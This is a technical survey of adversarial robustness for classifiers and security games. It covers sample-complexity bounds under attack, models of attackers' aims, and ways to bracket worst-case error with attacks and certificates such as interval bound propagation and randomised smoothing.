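For a linear classifier, a per-pixel attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the defender limits only the Euclidean length of the weights, that sum can be as large as √d times the limit, where d is the number of input dimensions. Yin and colleagues treat the general case, in which the p-norm of the weights is at most b and 1/p + 1/q = 1. They prove that the attack adds at most

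ε · b · d^(1/q) / √n

to the complexity of the classifier's scores. Multiplying the complexity of the scores by the steepest slope of the loss gives an upper limit on R. They also prove that the complexity under attack is never below the ordinary complexity, nor below a fixed fraction of the added term. The table gives the added term for CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, ε = 8/255, n = 50,000 and b = 1.

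| What the defender limits to 1 | Growth with d | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute weights | None | 0.00014 |
| Euclidean length of the weights | √d | 0.0078 |
| Largest absolute weight | d | 0.43 |

The table shows why Yin and colleagues recommend penalising the sum of absolute weights, which reduced the gap between training and test performance in their MNIST experiments. It doesn't show that the first limit gives the best model, because the lower rows allow many more classifiers.

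The added term grows with d, but so does the ordinary complexity without an attacker, because the Euclidean length of an image grows with √d. If the root mean square brightness is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary complexity in the second row is at least 0.087, so the attack adds less than a tenth to it. For linear classifiers on such images, this term can't explain a large gap.

For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the complexity that includes a term proportional to ε√(d/n), whereas a known upper bound without an attacker depends on the dimension only logarithmically. Their lower bound applies to the whole class of networks, so a particular trained network may still do well on new data. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2019) extends the upper bounds to other norms, multiclass problems and deep networks. It treats the altered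 inputs as draws from a nearby distribution and bounds the loss on the worst such distribution. The sampling terms in this bound also shrink as 1/√n.

The budget enters differently if the attacker has a finite number k of alterations for each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, prove that a sample size of the order of

(v · k log k + log(1/ω)) / ξ²

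keeps the gap below ξ for two classes, where v is again the VC dimension. The same sample covers every random mixture of the classifiers, because mixing does not raise the Rademacher complexity. Their proof replaces v by at most 2k·log₂(3k)·v. With ten weather effects per image, that is about 98v, so the guaranteed error grows by a factor of up to about ten. With per-pixel changes, k is so large that the bound is useless.

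### Removing the cost by voting

The required sample size need not depend on the attack set. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that, ignoring the dependence on ω, a number of examples proportional to v/ξ is enough if some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack, and a number proportional to v/ξ² is enough otherwise. These rates match those for learning without an attacker. Earlier general methods could need a number of examples exponential in v, which was one reason to allow slack in the budget. Hanneke and Shaeiri need no slack, and they credit Montasser with an independent and slightly earlier proof for the error-free case.

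Choosing the single classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the sample can still fail. Their method, binomial bagging, trains many and lets them vote:

1. Keep each training example with probability 1/2, and find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the examples kept.
2. Do this for every possible subset of the examples.
3. Give each input the label that most of these classifiers choose. If no classifier in the class is free of errors under attack, learn the voting threshold from separate examples instead.

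In the error-free case, the proof tests the vote on examples left out of its training. Suppose the vote trained without example i mislabels z, an altered version of example i. At least half of the classifiers trained without i are wrong at z, while every classifier trained with i is right. A classifier's mistakes therefore show which examples its training subset omitted. Classifiers from a class with VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of patterns of mistakes, too few to identify many omissions. Counting these patterns shows that at most 60v examples in any sample can fail the test.

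For v = 10 and a sample of 50,000, the expected worst-case error is therefore at most 600/50,000, or 1.2%. But the VC dimension usually grows with the number of parameters, and for v = 1,000,000 the same formula gives 1,200, or 120,000%. The theorem also assumes an exact minimiser for every subset, so it has the same problem as the attack search. A random selection of subsets can replace the full set, but the number needed may still be very large.

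These rates hold for the hardest data distribution, but an attacker can also make an easy distribution much harder to learn. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and others about two separated, round clouds of points in d dimensions. The number of examples needed to tell the clouds apart is fixed without an attacker but grows with √d when there is one.

### When the best model is outside the class

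A model can be close to the best in its class and still be poor, because the class may contain no good model. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, compare a trained network with the best function of a given smoothness, which the network may be unable to represent exactly. They split the excess worst-case loss into two parts:

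excess loss ≤ sampling error + approximation error

Suppose the best smooth function has a worst-case loss of 0.15. A small network class contains a model with a loss of 0.30 and has a sampling error of 0.02, so its excess loss is at most 0.17. A larger class contains a model with a loss of 0.18 but has a sampling error of 0.20, so its excess loss is at most 0.23. Four times the data might halve the sampling errors, which would lower the bounds to 0.16 for the small class and 0.13 for the larger one. The small class improves very little because its approximation error stays at 0.15.

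Liu and colleagues increase the network's size with the sample size to balance the two parts. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is n^(−s/(2d + 3s)) plus a term proportional to ε, where s measures the smoothness of the target function. The second term also shrinks as n grows for general losses with a bounded slope, but it stays at ε in their bound for classification.

With two input dimensions and s = 1, halving the bound's first term takes 128 times as much data. For CIFAR-10, it would take 2^6147 times as much, a number with 1,851 digits. Real images presumably have far more structure than the bound assumes, but a defender can't use the bound to guarantee anything about an image classifier.

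### Robust overfitting

The sampling gap can also widen during training. Continued adversarial training can lower the loss under attack on the training images while the network becomes less robust on new ones, an observation Hanneke and Shaeiri credit to Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020). Robey and colleagues attribute this robust overfitting to the surrogate loss.

A low training loss is then a poor guide to W(θ), but a defender can get a usable estimate from held-out images. Suppose training saves 200 versions of the network, and the defender keeps the one with the lowest error under a fixed attack on 1,000 images that training never used. Only an underestimate of the error can break the guarantee, so the 2 inside the logarithm of the finite-game formula drops out. The allowance is √(ln(200/0.05)/2,000), or 0.064. With probability at least 95%, the chosen network's true error under that attack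 is at most 6.4 points above its held-out error. With 10,000 images, the allowance falls to 2.0 points. The attack's shortfall δ must be added to the allowance, because using held-out images doesn't make the attack stronger.

Extra training data reduces the gap itself. For a fixed class, the bounds above generally fall as 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many images. Images from a generative model are easier to collect, but they add an error that doesn't average out. If a model's worst-case loss can differ by up to κ between real and generated images, and a share g of the training set is generated, the training objective can be off by a further gκ. With 50,000 real images, a million generated ones and κ = 0.05, this error can reach 0.048, and adding more generated images brings that limit closer to 0.05.

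In practice, extra data has helped more against some types of attack than others, as the MultiRobustBench scores showed. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri listed as an open question whether voting can reduce robust overfitting, since their theorem concerns exact minimisers, which adversarial training only approximates.

### Payoffs learned during play

Some defenders have no sample to start with and must learn the payoffs from the attacks they face. Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025) study such a defender in *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs*. The defender points sensors at parts of a building while an intruder chooses a path through it. A sensor detects an intruder at a watched location with an unknown probability. The payoff is the logarithm of the probability that every sensor misses the intruder, adjusted for the costs of the sensors' orientations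 and the intruder's path.

If all sensors have the same p, then p determines the whole payoff table. In each round, the defender estimates p from past hits and misses, solves the estimated game and draws an orientation for each sensor from the resulting mixture. It then learns the intruder's path and which sensors detected the intruder. A real defender may learn less, since it may never find out about an intruder whom every sensor missed.

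Let V be the largest number of sensor readings on any path and p_max a known upper limit on p. After t rounds, the payoff error is at most about V/(1 − p_max) · √(ln(2/ω)/(2t)), provided the defender has averaged at least one reading per round. Bhargav and colleagues add up the resulting losses. Their regret is the total expected loss over T rounds minus T times the value of the game, which differs from the regret defined earlier for a player's best reply. With probability at least 1 − ω, it is at most

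2√2 · V/(1 − p_max) · √(T ln(2T/ω))

They prove this for an intruder who doesn't play the equilibrium strategy, and give a factor of 5√2 for one who does. The 2τ bound for payoff errors covers every reply by the intruder, so the smaller factor holds in both cases.

The average regret per round goes to zero, but slowly. One of the simulated games has p = 0.8, between 10 and 20 readings per pairing, and 1,000 rounds. If the defender knows only that p is at most 0.9, the formula with ω = 0.05 allows an average regret of 58 per round, while the payoffs before costs span only about 16. In the simulation, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so the algorithm learned even though the bound guaranteed nothing at 1,000 rounds.

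If each sensor has its own detection probability, the defender must also try sensors it knows little about, which it does by assuming each sensor is as good as the data plausibly allow. Ten sensors with four orientations each have 1,048,576 joint settings but only ten unknown probabilities. Learning those probabilities instead of every payoff cuts the main factor in the regret bound from 1,024 to 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

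### What a regret bound leaves open for one deployment

A regret bound limits total regret, so it permits large losses in individual rounds. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, but the defender could have lost an extra 1 in each of the first 100 rounds. Guarantees for long-run play with known payoffs have the same problem. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) claims that no other schedule can guarantee better detection, but only "over a sufficiently long horizon", so the guarantee does not apply to someone guarding a building against a single break-in.

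A defender with zero regret can still miss many intruders. If the best possible mixture misses 30% of them, so does the defender. The logarithm can also favour the wrong mixture. Tossing a coin between an orientation that misses 1% of intruders and one that misses 99% gives a lower average log-miss probability than always using an orientation that misses 20%, but it misses half of the intruders.

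Finally, regret depends on the paths that past intruders took. If they all took the north corridor, the defender can have low regret without any readings from the southern sensors. A guarantee for the next intruder requires a bound on the current mixture's loss against every path, and that bound requires enough readings from every sensor the mixture relies on.

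## Does it matter if the attacker's aims are misjudged?

The worst-case loss W(θ) limits the damage from any attacker who stays inside the attack set, whatever their aims. A defender who trains for the worst case therefore keeps this guarantee even after misjudging those aims, but may accept a higher loss than necessary to protect against attacks that nobody would choose. Game theorists have tried to avoid this extra loss by modelling what the attacker wants. The defender's guaranteed loss then depends on the attacker model, and a tiny error in that model can raise the loss a great deal.

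### Why the bound holds for any aim

The bound holds whatever the attacker's payoffs, skill or rationality, because no alteration in the assumed set S(x) can cause a loss above the maximum over S(x). It therefore covers both a spammer who wants sales and a vandal who alters messages at random, provided that their alterations stay within S(x) and the inputs come from the distribution P.

### The price of pessimism

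Suppose a company must choose between two spam filters. Filter A checks links and filter B ignores them. Each entry is the share of spam that gets through.

| | Misspell words, keep the link | Misspell words, remove the link | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Filter B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A spammer who earns money only when someone clicks the link will never remove it. The minimax defender still chooses B to guard against an attack that no spammer wants to make. The guarantee of 0.20 holds, but 20% of the spam gets through instead of 5%. Choosing a filter at random for each message doesn't help, because any use of A pushes the worst case above 0.20.

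The defender who chooses A takes the opposite risk. If the attacker only wants to clog inboxes, 60% of the messages get through.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011) argue in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that the assumption behind minimax training is often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants.

### Predicting the attacker's reply

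Their alternative is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The defender leads by publishing a model, and the attacker then chooses the alteration that is best by the attacker's own measure. The defender solves

min over θ of [ max over a in B(θ) of L(θ, a) ]

where B(θ) is the set of attacks that are best for the attacker against model θ. If several attacks tie, the maximum assumes that the attacker picks the one that hurts the defender most. Since B(θ) is only part of the attack set, the promised loss is never above W(θ), and it equals W(θ) if the attacker's only aim is to raise the defender's loss. (The surrogate loss in Robey and colleagues' training method also gave the two sides different objectives, but there both sides still cared about errors.)

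To find B(θ), the defender needs the attacker's whole cost function. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, this function is the attacker's loss from the filter's score plus a penalty for changing messages. If the attacker's loss rises in proportion to the spam score and all messages matter equally, the attacker lowers every score by the same amount κ. The defender then trains a standard linear filter, but with a required margin of 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail. As the penalty for changing messages grows, κ shrinks to zero and the result approaches the standard filter.

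The penalty for changing messages strongly affects the predicted attack. In another version, with a logistic loss, the modelled attacker adds about 15 words to each spam message and deletes about 18 when the weight on this penalty is 4. When the weight is 1,024, it adds and deletes fewer than one word each.

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four email collections, training on 400 older messages at a time and testing on later ones. The logistic version did significantly better than their worst-case version in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. An older worst-case filter lost to the logistic version by only 30 to 18 and beat their worst-case version by 39 to 10. The way a worst-case filter is built therefore matters a lot too, and modelling the attacker's aims probably doesn't explain the whole 48-to-9 gap. The people who wrote the test emails had never seen any of these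 filters, so the experiment measures how well the filters coped with changes in spam over time, not whether the model predicts attackers' replies.

A model of the attacker's aims still needs limits on what the attacker can do. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, give the example of a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. Without a limit, the modelled owner would claim to live next door to the station, which a surveyor would easily spot as false. They therefore require the altered data to stay similar to the original, as measured by cosine similarity. This measure ignores scale, so an owner who doubled every number on the form would still meet the requirement. When several replies serve the attacker equally well, they too assume the attacker picks the one that is worst for the learner.

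### When the defender is unsure of the aims

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's costs can assign probabilities to them. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) proposed a game based on this idea, and *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) extended it to a broader class of costs. The attacker wants each prediction to be close to some target but is penalised for changing the data. A weight c, which only the attacker knows, sets how much the target matters. At a Bayesian equilibrium, the attacker's strategy is a best reply to the defender's model for every value of c, and the model minimises the defender's expected cost against that strategy over a prior distribution for c.

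Suppose a house is worth £400,000, the owner wants a valuation of £500,000, and the model simply returns the value that the owner reports. If the owner minimises c(report − 500)² + (report − 400)², in thousands of pounds, the best report is

(400 + 500c)/(1 + c)

The owner reports £450,000 if c = 1 and £475,000 if c = 3, so a defender who planned for c = 1 but meets c = 3 faces an overvaluation of £75,000 instead of £50,000. Misjudging c does limited harm here because the owner's best report changes gradually with c and never exceeds the target. But the defender must also know the target and the form of the costs, and have a reasonable prior.

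The two players in this game move without seeing each other's choice, so it matters that there is only one equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer warn that in such games both players can do arbitrarily badly if they play strategies from different equilibria. Großhans and colleagues gave conditions for a unique equilibrium with quadratic costs like those above, and Guo and colleagues gave conditions for convex, smooth costs in general.

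*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) uses a list of attacker types instead. The defender knows what each type gains from every possible attack, detected or not, but not which type is attacking. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The paper's credit card example has one type, who gains the amount of the transaction if the bank misses the fraud and nothing otherwise. The bank's best rule is to flag a payment of amount A with probability 1 − G/A, or never if A is below G, where G is the attacker's expected gain from any payment of at least G.

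G is the most a fraudster can gain per attempt, on average. With G = €70, the bank flags a €700 payment 90% of the time and a €7,000 payment 99% of the time, so the expected theft is €70 in both cases. A smaller G means more false alarms. The rule flagged about 90% of €700 payments when blocking a valid payment cost the bank 0.6% of the payment's amount, but only about 10% when it cost 7.4%.

The limit G holds for careless fraudsters as well as clever ones, because no amount yields them more than G on average. This is the minimax argument applied to one type at a time. The defender can learn from labelled examples how common each type is and what legitimate data look like, but it can't learn the payoffs that way and has to supply them.

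If the defender's prior over attacker types is wrong, the actual loss differs from the expected loss in proportion to the error. In the spam example, let s be the share of attackers who are vandals, who remove the link. Filter A lets through 0.05 + 0.55s of the spam, which is less than B does when s is below about 27%. A defender who believes s is 10% chooses A and expects a loss of 0.105. If s is really 60%, the loss is 0.38.

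### Small errors that change the reply

Errors about the attacker's payoffs can do far more harm. Suppose a spammer earns something from a delivered message without a link, perhaps because a few readers search for the product. Filter A lets through 5% of messages with the link and 60% of messages without it. If a delivered message without a link is worth 8% as much as one with a link, removing the link earns 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.048 per message sent, less than the 0.05 from keeping it. If it is worth 9%, removing the link earns 0.054, so the spammer does better by removing it.

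A defender who estimates 8% when the truth is 9% expects a loss of 0.05 and gets 0.60, even though the estimate of the attacker's payoff was off by only 0.006. By the 2τ bound, an error of that size in the defender's own payoffs would have added at most 0.012 to the loss. No such bound covers the attacker's payoffs, because a small change in them can lead the attacker to choose a different attack, which may be much worse for the defender. The minimax defender's loss is 0.20 at both 8% and 9%.

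Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, study a related failure in a network security game. The defender decides how likely each of 16 machines is to carry a decoy, and the attacker sees these probabilities and picks a target. They model an imperfect attacker with a quantal response, in which

probability of attacking target j is proportional to exp(λ · attacker's payoff from j)

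λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and when λ is large it almost always picks the best target. If one of two targets is better by a single point, the attacker picks it 62% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 88% of the time at λ = 2.

The standard solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. Ties are common because defenders often make the most attractive target less attractive only until the attacker is indifferent between it and the next one. In the main game, five targets tie: three servers and two gateways. The standard solution gives a loss of 76.92 points because it assumes the attacker always chooses a server. But a quantal attacker chooses all five targets equally often, and the defender loses about 78.2 points when a gateway is attacked. The average loss is (3 × 76.92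 + 2 × 78.2)/5 = 77.43, and the simulated losses were between 77.41 and 77.45.

Half a point is a small error, but its effect depends on how much the losses from the tied targets differ. Under an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, nine targets tied, with losses from 63.1 to 91.7. The standard solution predicted a loss of 63.1, but the actual loss was about 80.

The usual defence of the tie-breaking rule works only for a perfect attacker. It holds that the defender could shift its strategy very slightly to make the preferred target strictly best. But the defender has to open a gap of ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 points, to make an attacker with λ = 2 prefer one target to another by ten to one. Brückner and Scheffer, and Benfield and colleagues, avoid this error by assuming the worst among tied replies, but their rule doesn't cover an attacker who settles for a target just short of the best.

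### Misjudging the attacker's rationality

Rahman and colleagues also computed the best strategy against a quantal attacker for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each strategy against the same six true values. All 36 combinations did better than the standard strategy, by 0.03 to 0.49 points. (The grid's axis labels appear to be swapped. As printed, a strategy built for the attacker's true λ often does worse than one built for a wrong value, which shouldn't happen.) The table gives the defender's losses for three strategies.

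| Defender's assumption | True λ = 0.5 | True λ = 2 | True λ = 10 | True λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attacker, ties favour the defender | 77.41 | 77.45 | 77.45 | 77.45 |
| λ = 2 | 77.36 | 77.28 | 77.15 | 77.16 |
| All six values equally likely | 77.37 | 77.30 | 77.08 | 77.06 |

Misjudging λ worsens the result by about 0.1 points here, a much smaller effect than that of the favourable ties. All the gains are small, at most 0.6% of the loss. The gains of 46% to 175% reported in the abstract come from a separate set of 25 games, each with its own payoff scale.

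The strategy for λ = 2 was less dependable against attackers who don't follow the quantal formula. Against 18 attackers, some of them quantal, it beat the standard strategy 12 times, roughly tied twice and lost four times. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against attackers who usually or always pick a single best target. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who resolves near-ties in the way that hurts the defender most.

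In a smaller game with eight machines, the defender's lowest achievable loss was higher against an error-prone attacker (51.19 at λ = 0.5) than against a perfect one (48.94). This can happen because the game isn't zero-sum, so an attacker's mistake may hurt the attacker and hurt the defender even more. In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistake can only help a defender whose strategy is fixed, which is why a minimax defender can safely assume a perfect opponent.

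These results come from two networks built from the same eight vulnerabilities, in a game that involves decoys rather than classifiers. Rahman and colleagues also didn't test a minimax strategy, which guards against every possible target, so their results don't show how much the defender would have given up by using one.

### Which estimates have to be right

Every approach needs the defender's own losses. The table lists what else each one needs.

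| Approach | What the attacker can do | What the attacker wants | How well the attacker chooses | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Attack set | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Stackelberg | Cost or limit of changes | Full cost function | Always picks a best reply | None |
| Bayesian regression | Cost of changes | Targets and form of the costs | Always picks a best reply | Prior over the weight c |
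| Attacker types | All possible inputs | Payoffs for each type | Nothing, for the limit on gains | Share of each type, learned from data |
| Quantal | List of targets | Payoff from each target | Rough value of λ | None |

Minimax training needs the fewest estimates, but the choice of attack set often depends on an unstated judgement about the attacker's aims. A defender who leaves out link removal, believing no spammer would do it, will choose filter A, as would a defender who modelled the spammer's profits. If that belief is wrong, the loss is 0.60 in both cases.

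A defender with some confidence in an attacker model can minimise the loss against that attacker while keeping the worst-case loss W(θ) below a limit. In the spam example, using filter A for a random 20% of messages lowers the loss against ordinary spammers from 0.20 to 0.17. If the attacker model is wrong, the loss can reach 0.28, up from a worst case of 0.20 without this change. It could reach 0.60 if the defender relied on the model completely.

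## How can the remaining error be measured?

A defender can't compute the worst-case loss of a large network exactly, but can bound it from both sides. Attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, and certificates give an upper bound. The gap between the two is less than one percentage point for some networks, but for others the certificate rules out almost nothing.

### The bracket

For a fixed model, attack set and sample of test images,

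error rate found by the attack ≤ worst-case error rate ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed alteration changes the predicted label. Both conditions are needed because a proof of stability can also hold when the model is confidently wrong, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out.

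*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both ends of the bracket for pairs of networks, a teacher and a student, that share the same seven-layer architecture. The teacher had ordinary adversarial training. The student was trained both to match the teacher's predictions and to lower an upper bound on its own worst-case loss. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for per-pixel (ℓ∞) budgets.

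| Network and budget | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 | 27.6% to about 100% |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 31.6% to 34.9% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 | 58.0% to about 100% |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 63.3% to 64.2% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. At 8/255, the student's bracket leaves only 85 of them undecided, and at 2/255 it leaves 331.

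The teacher at 8/255 may well be more robust than the student, since its error rate under AutoAttack was 5.3 points lower. But a defender who needs a guarantee can rely only on the student's 64.2%, and must accept almost 20 points less accuracy on unaltered images.

The teacher's "about 0" is a rough figure because it comes from only ten images. Melis and colleagues tried to certify each one with a time limit of 1,000 seconds, and failed on all ten. If those images were typical, certified accuracy could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Trying all 4,199 images that survived AutoAttack at 8/255 could take seven weeks at that time limit.

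The bracket also applies only to the test images. For 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 1.2 points at 95% confidence, so the student's worst-case error rate on new images is at most 65.4%. For this network, the allowance is larger than the 0.85-point gap between attack and certificate. It holds only if nobody used the test images to choose the training settings. Melis and colleagues chose some settings partly based on certified accuracy, and they don't describe a separate set of images for that purpose.

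### Lower bounds from attacks

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the model on the altered image, so the lower bound needs no assumptions about the search. But a poor search makes it too low.

AutoAttack, the usual test for image classifiers, runs four searches with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

- A version of PGD raises the cross-entropy and shortens its steps automatically when progress stalls.
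- The same search, aimed at one wrong label at a time, uses a rescaled difference between scores. A network can't flatten this loss merely by inflating all its scores.
- A third search looks for the closest misclassified image and succeeds if that image is within the budget.
- The last search changes random square patches and keeps any change that raises the loss. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others.

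Croce and Hein introduced the suite in 2020, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, and applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, the accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The designers of most of those defences had tested them only against attacks they chose and tuned themselves.

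Fixed settings make results comparable, but researchers can overfit to a fixed suite of attacks. Choosing the best-scoring variant of a defence favours variants whose errors the suite misses, just as choosing the model with the lowest estimated loss favours models whose loss is underestimated. RobustBench ranks defences with AutoAttack, a fixed suite, so its maintainers also invite evaluations with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence.

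Measured robustness has improved since those early evaluations. RobustBench lists a network from 2019 with 59.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best figure that Brau and colleagues cite in October 2026 is 74%, for a network that Bartoldson and colleagues described in 2024. Brau and colleagues don't state the attack budget, though 8/255 per pixel is usual for CIFAR-10. Training the 2024 network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that such training can reach at most about 90%, and that getting there would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

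### Interval bound propagation

A certificate must cover every allowed alteration at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single image.

1. Give each pixel the interval from ε below its value to ε above it.
2. At a layer that computes weighted sums, find each sum at the centre of the intervals. The sum can differ from this by at most the total of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.
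3. At a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval.
4. At the output, compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label is still ahead, no allowed alteration causes an error.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1. The correct label's score is x₁ + x₂, and the wrong label's score is 9.5 times the ReLU of x₁ − x₂.

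| Quantity | Interval at ε = 0.08 | Interval at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.92 to 1.08 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Correct score, x₁ + x₂ | 1.84 to 2.16 | 1.80 to 2.20 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.16 to 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| After the ReLU | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Wrong score | 0 to 1.52 | 0 to 1.90 |
| Certified? | Yes | No |

At a budget of 0.10, IBP fails to certify a network that is robust. It compares a correct score of 1.80, which requires both inputs to be low, with a wrong score of 1.90, which requires x₁ to be high. No single alteration can produce both scores, and the correct score always stays at least 0.1 above the wrong one. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer.

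Branch and bound can recover the missing proof by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is below x₂, the wrong score is 0 and the correct score leads by at least 1.80. Otherwise the lead is 10.5x₂ − 8.5x₁, which is at least 9.45 − 9.35 = 0.1. With enough cases, branch and bound settles every image, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU whose input sign is uncertain. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every problem.

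Melis and colleagues therefore start with the test that needs the least compute. They run AutoAttack on each correctly classified image, and if the attack fails, they try IBP, then two tighter approximations, and finally branch and bound. Certifying the student took about 10 hours at 8/255 and three days at 2/255.

On Tiny-ImageNet, they also varied the weight given to the IBP bound in the student's training. As the weight fell, accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply. A defender who tested these networks only with attacks would therefore have preferred the ones with the weakest guarantees.

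### Randomised smoothing

IBP needs access to every layer of the network. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and certifies a new classifier built from it:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Let the network classify every copy, and output the most common label.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence limit p_A on the probability of the winning label, and an upper limit p_B on the probability of any other label.
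4. The output can't change for any alteration of Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) = 1.96. The formula holds because, under Gaussian noise, altering the image by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability by at most r/σ. This value can fall by at most r/σ for the most probable label and rise by at most r/σ for the second most probable, so the two values can't be equal until r reaches R.

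Suppose σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". With a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives p_A = 0.894, so p_B is at most 0.106. The radius is (0.25/2) × (1.249 + 1.249) = 0.31.

The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. With 100,000 unanimous votes for "cat", p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95. With 1,000, the radius is 0.62.

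The radius covers little of a per-pixel attack set. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a radius of 0.31 guarantees safety only up to about 1.4/255 per pixel. Even the unanimous vote guarantees safety only up to 4.4/255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which also uses 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, describes certified per-pixel radii as inherently small.

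The failure probability applies to each image separately. If a defender certifies 10,000 images with a failure probability of 0.001 each, up to ten certificates may be false on average. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the defender also has to run the vote when the model is deployed.

### Networks with a built-in limit

For the continuity bound on a wrong attack budget, multiplying the layers' amplification factors gave a uselessly large K. Lipschitz networks avoid this by restricting every layer so that it can't amplify a change at all. The limit L for the whole network is then at most 1. For Euclidean changes, the certified radius is

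(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

which takes a single pass through the network. The restriction matters more than the size of the lead. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but it vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

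The certificate is false if the software underestimates L. A common algorithm for measuring a layer's amplification approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a figure that is too low. If the algorithm underestimates each of ten layers by 2%, the certified radius is 22% too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In a demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than it had left uncertified. Attacking certified images within the certified radius is therefore a useful check, because a single success proves that the certifier is wrong.

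| Certificate | Attack set | Confidence | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with branch and bound | Per-pixel budget | Certain, if the software and its rounding are correct | Up to 1,000 seconds in the tests by Melis and colleagues |
| Lipschitz network | Changes up to a set size in one norm | Certain, if L is a true upper limit | One pass |
| Randomised smoothing | Euclidean budget | 99.9% per image in the example | 100,000 passes in the example |

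All three certificates assume that the attacker stays within the stated distance, so an attacker who bends the image can still succeed.

### The best certified figures

In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, their own method has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (65.08%) and on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 (28.19%). SortNet, a Lipschitz network from 2022, has the highest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (40.39%). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports that Lipschitz methods lead at that budget.

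SortNet's certified accuracy is about 40%, roughly 34 points below the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps under attack. SortNet's worst-case error rate on the test images is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 60%, while the other network's could be anything from 26% upwards. Because the figures belong to different networks, they don't give both a lower and an upper bound on either network's error.

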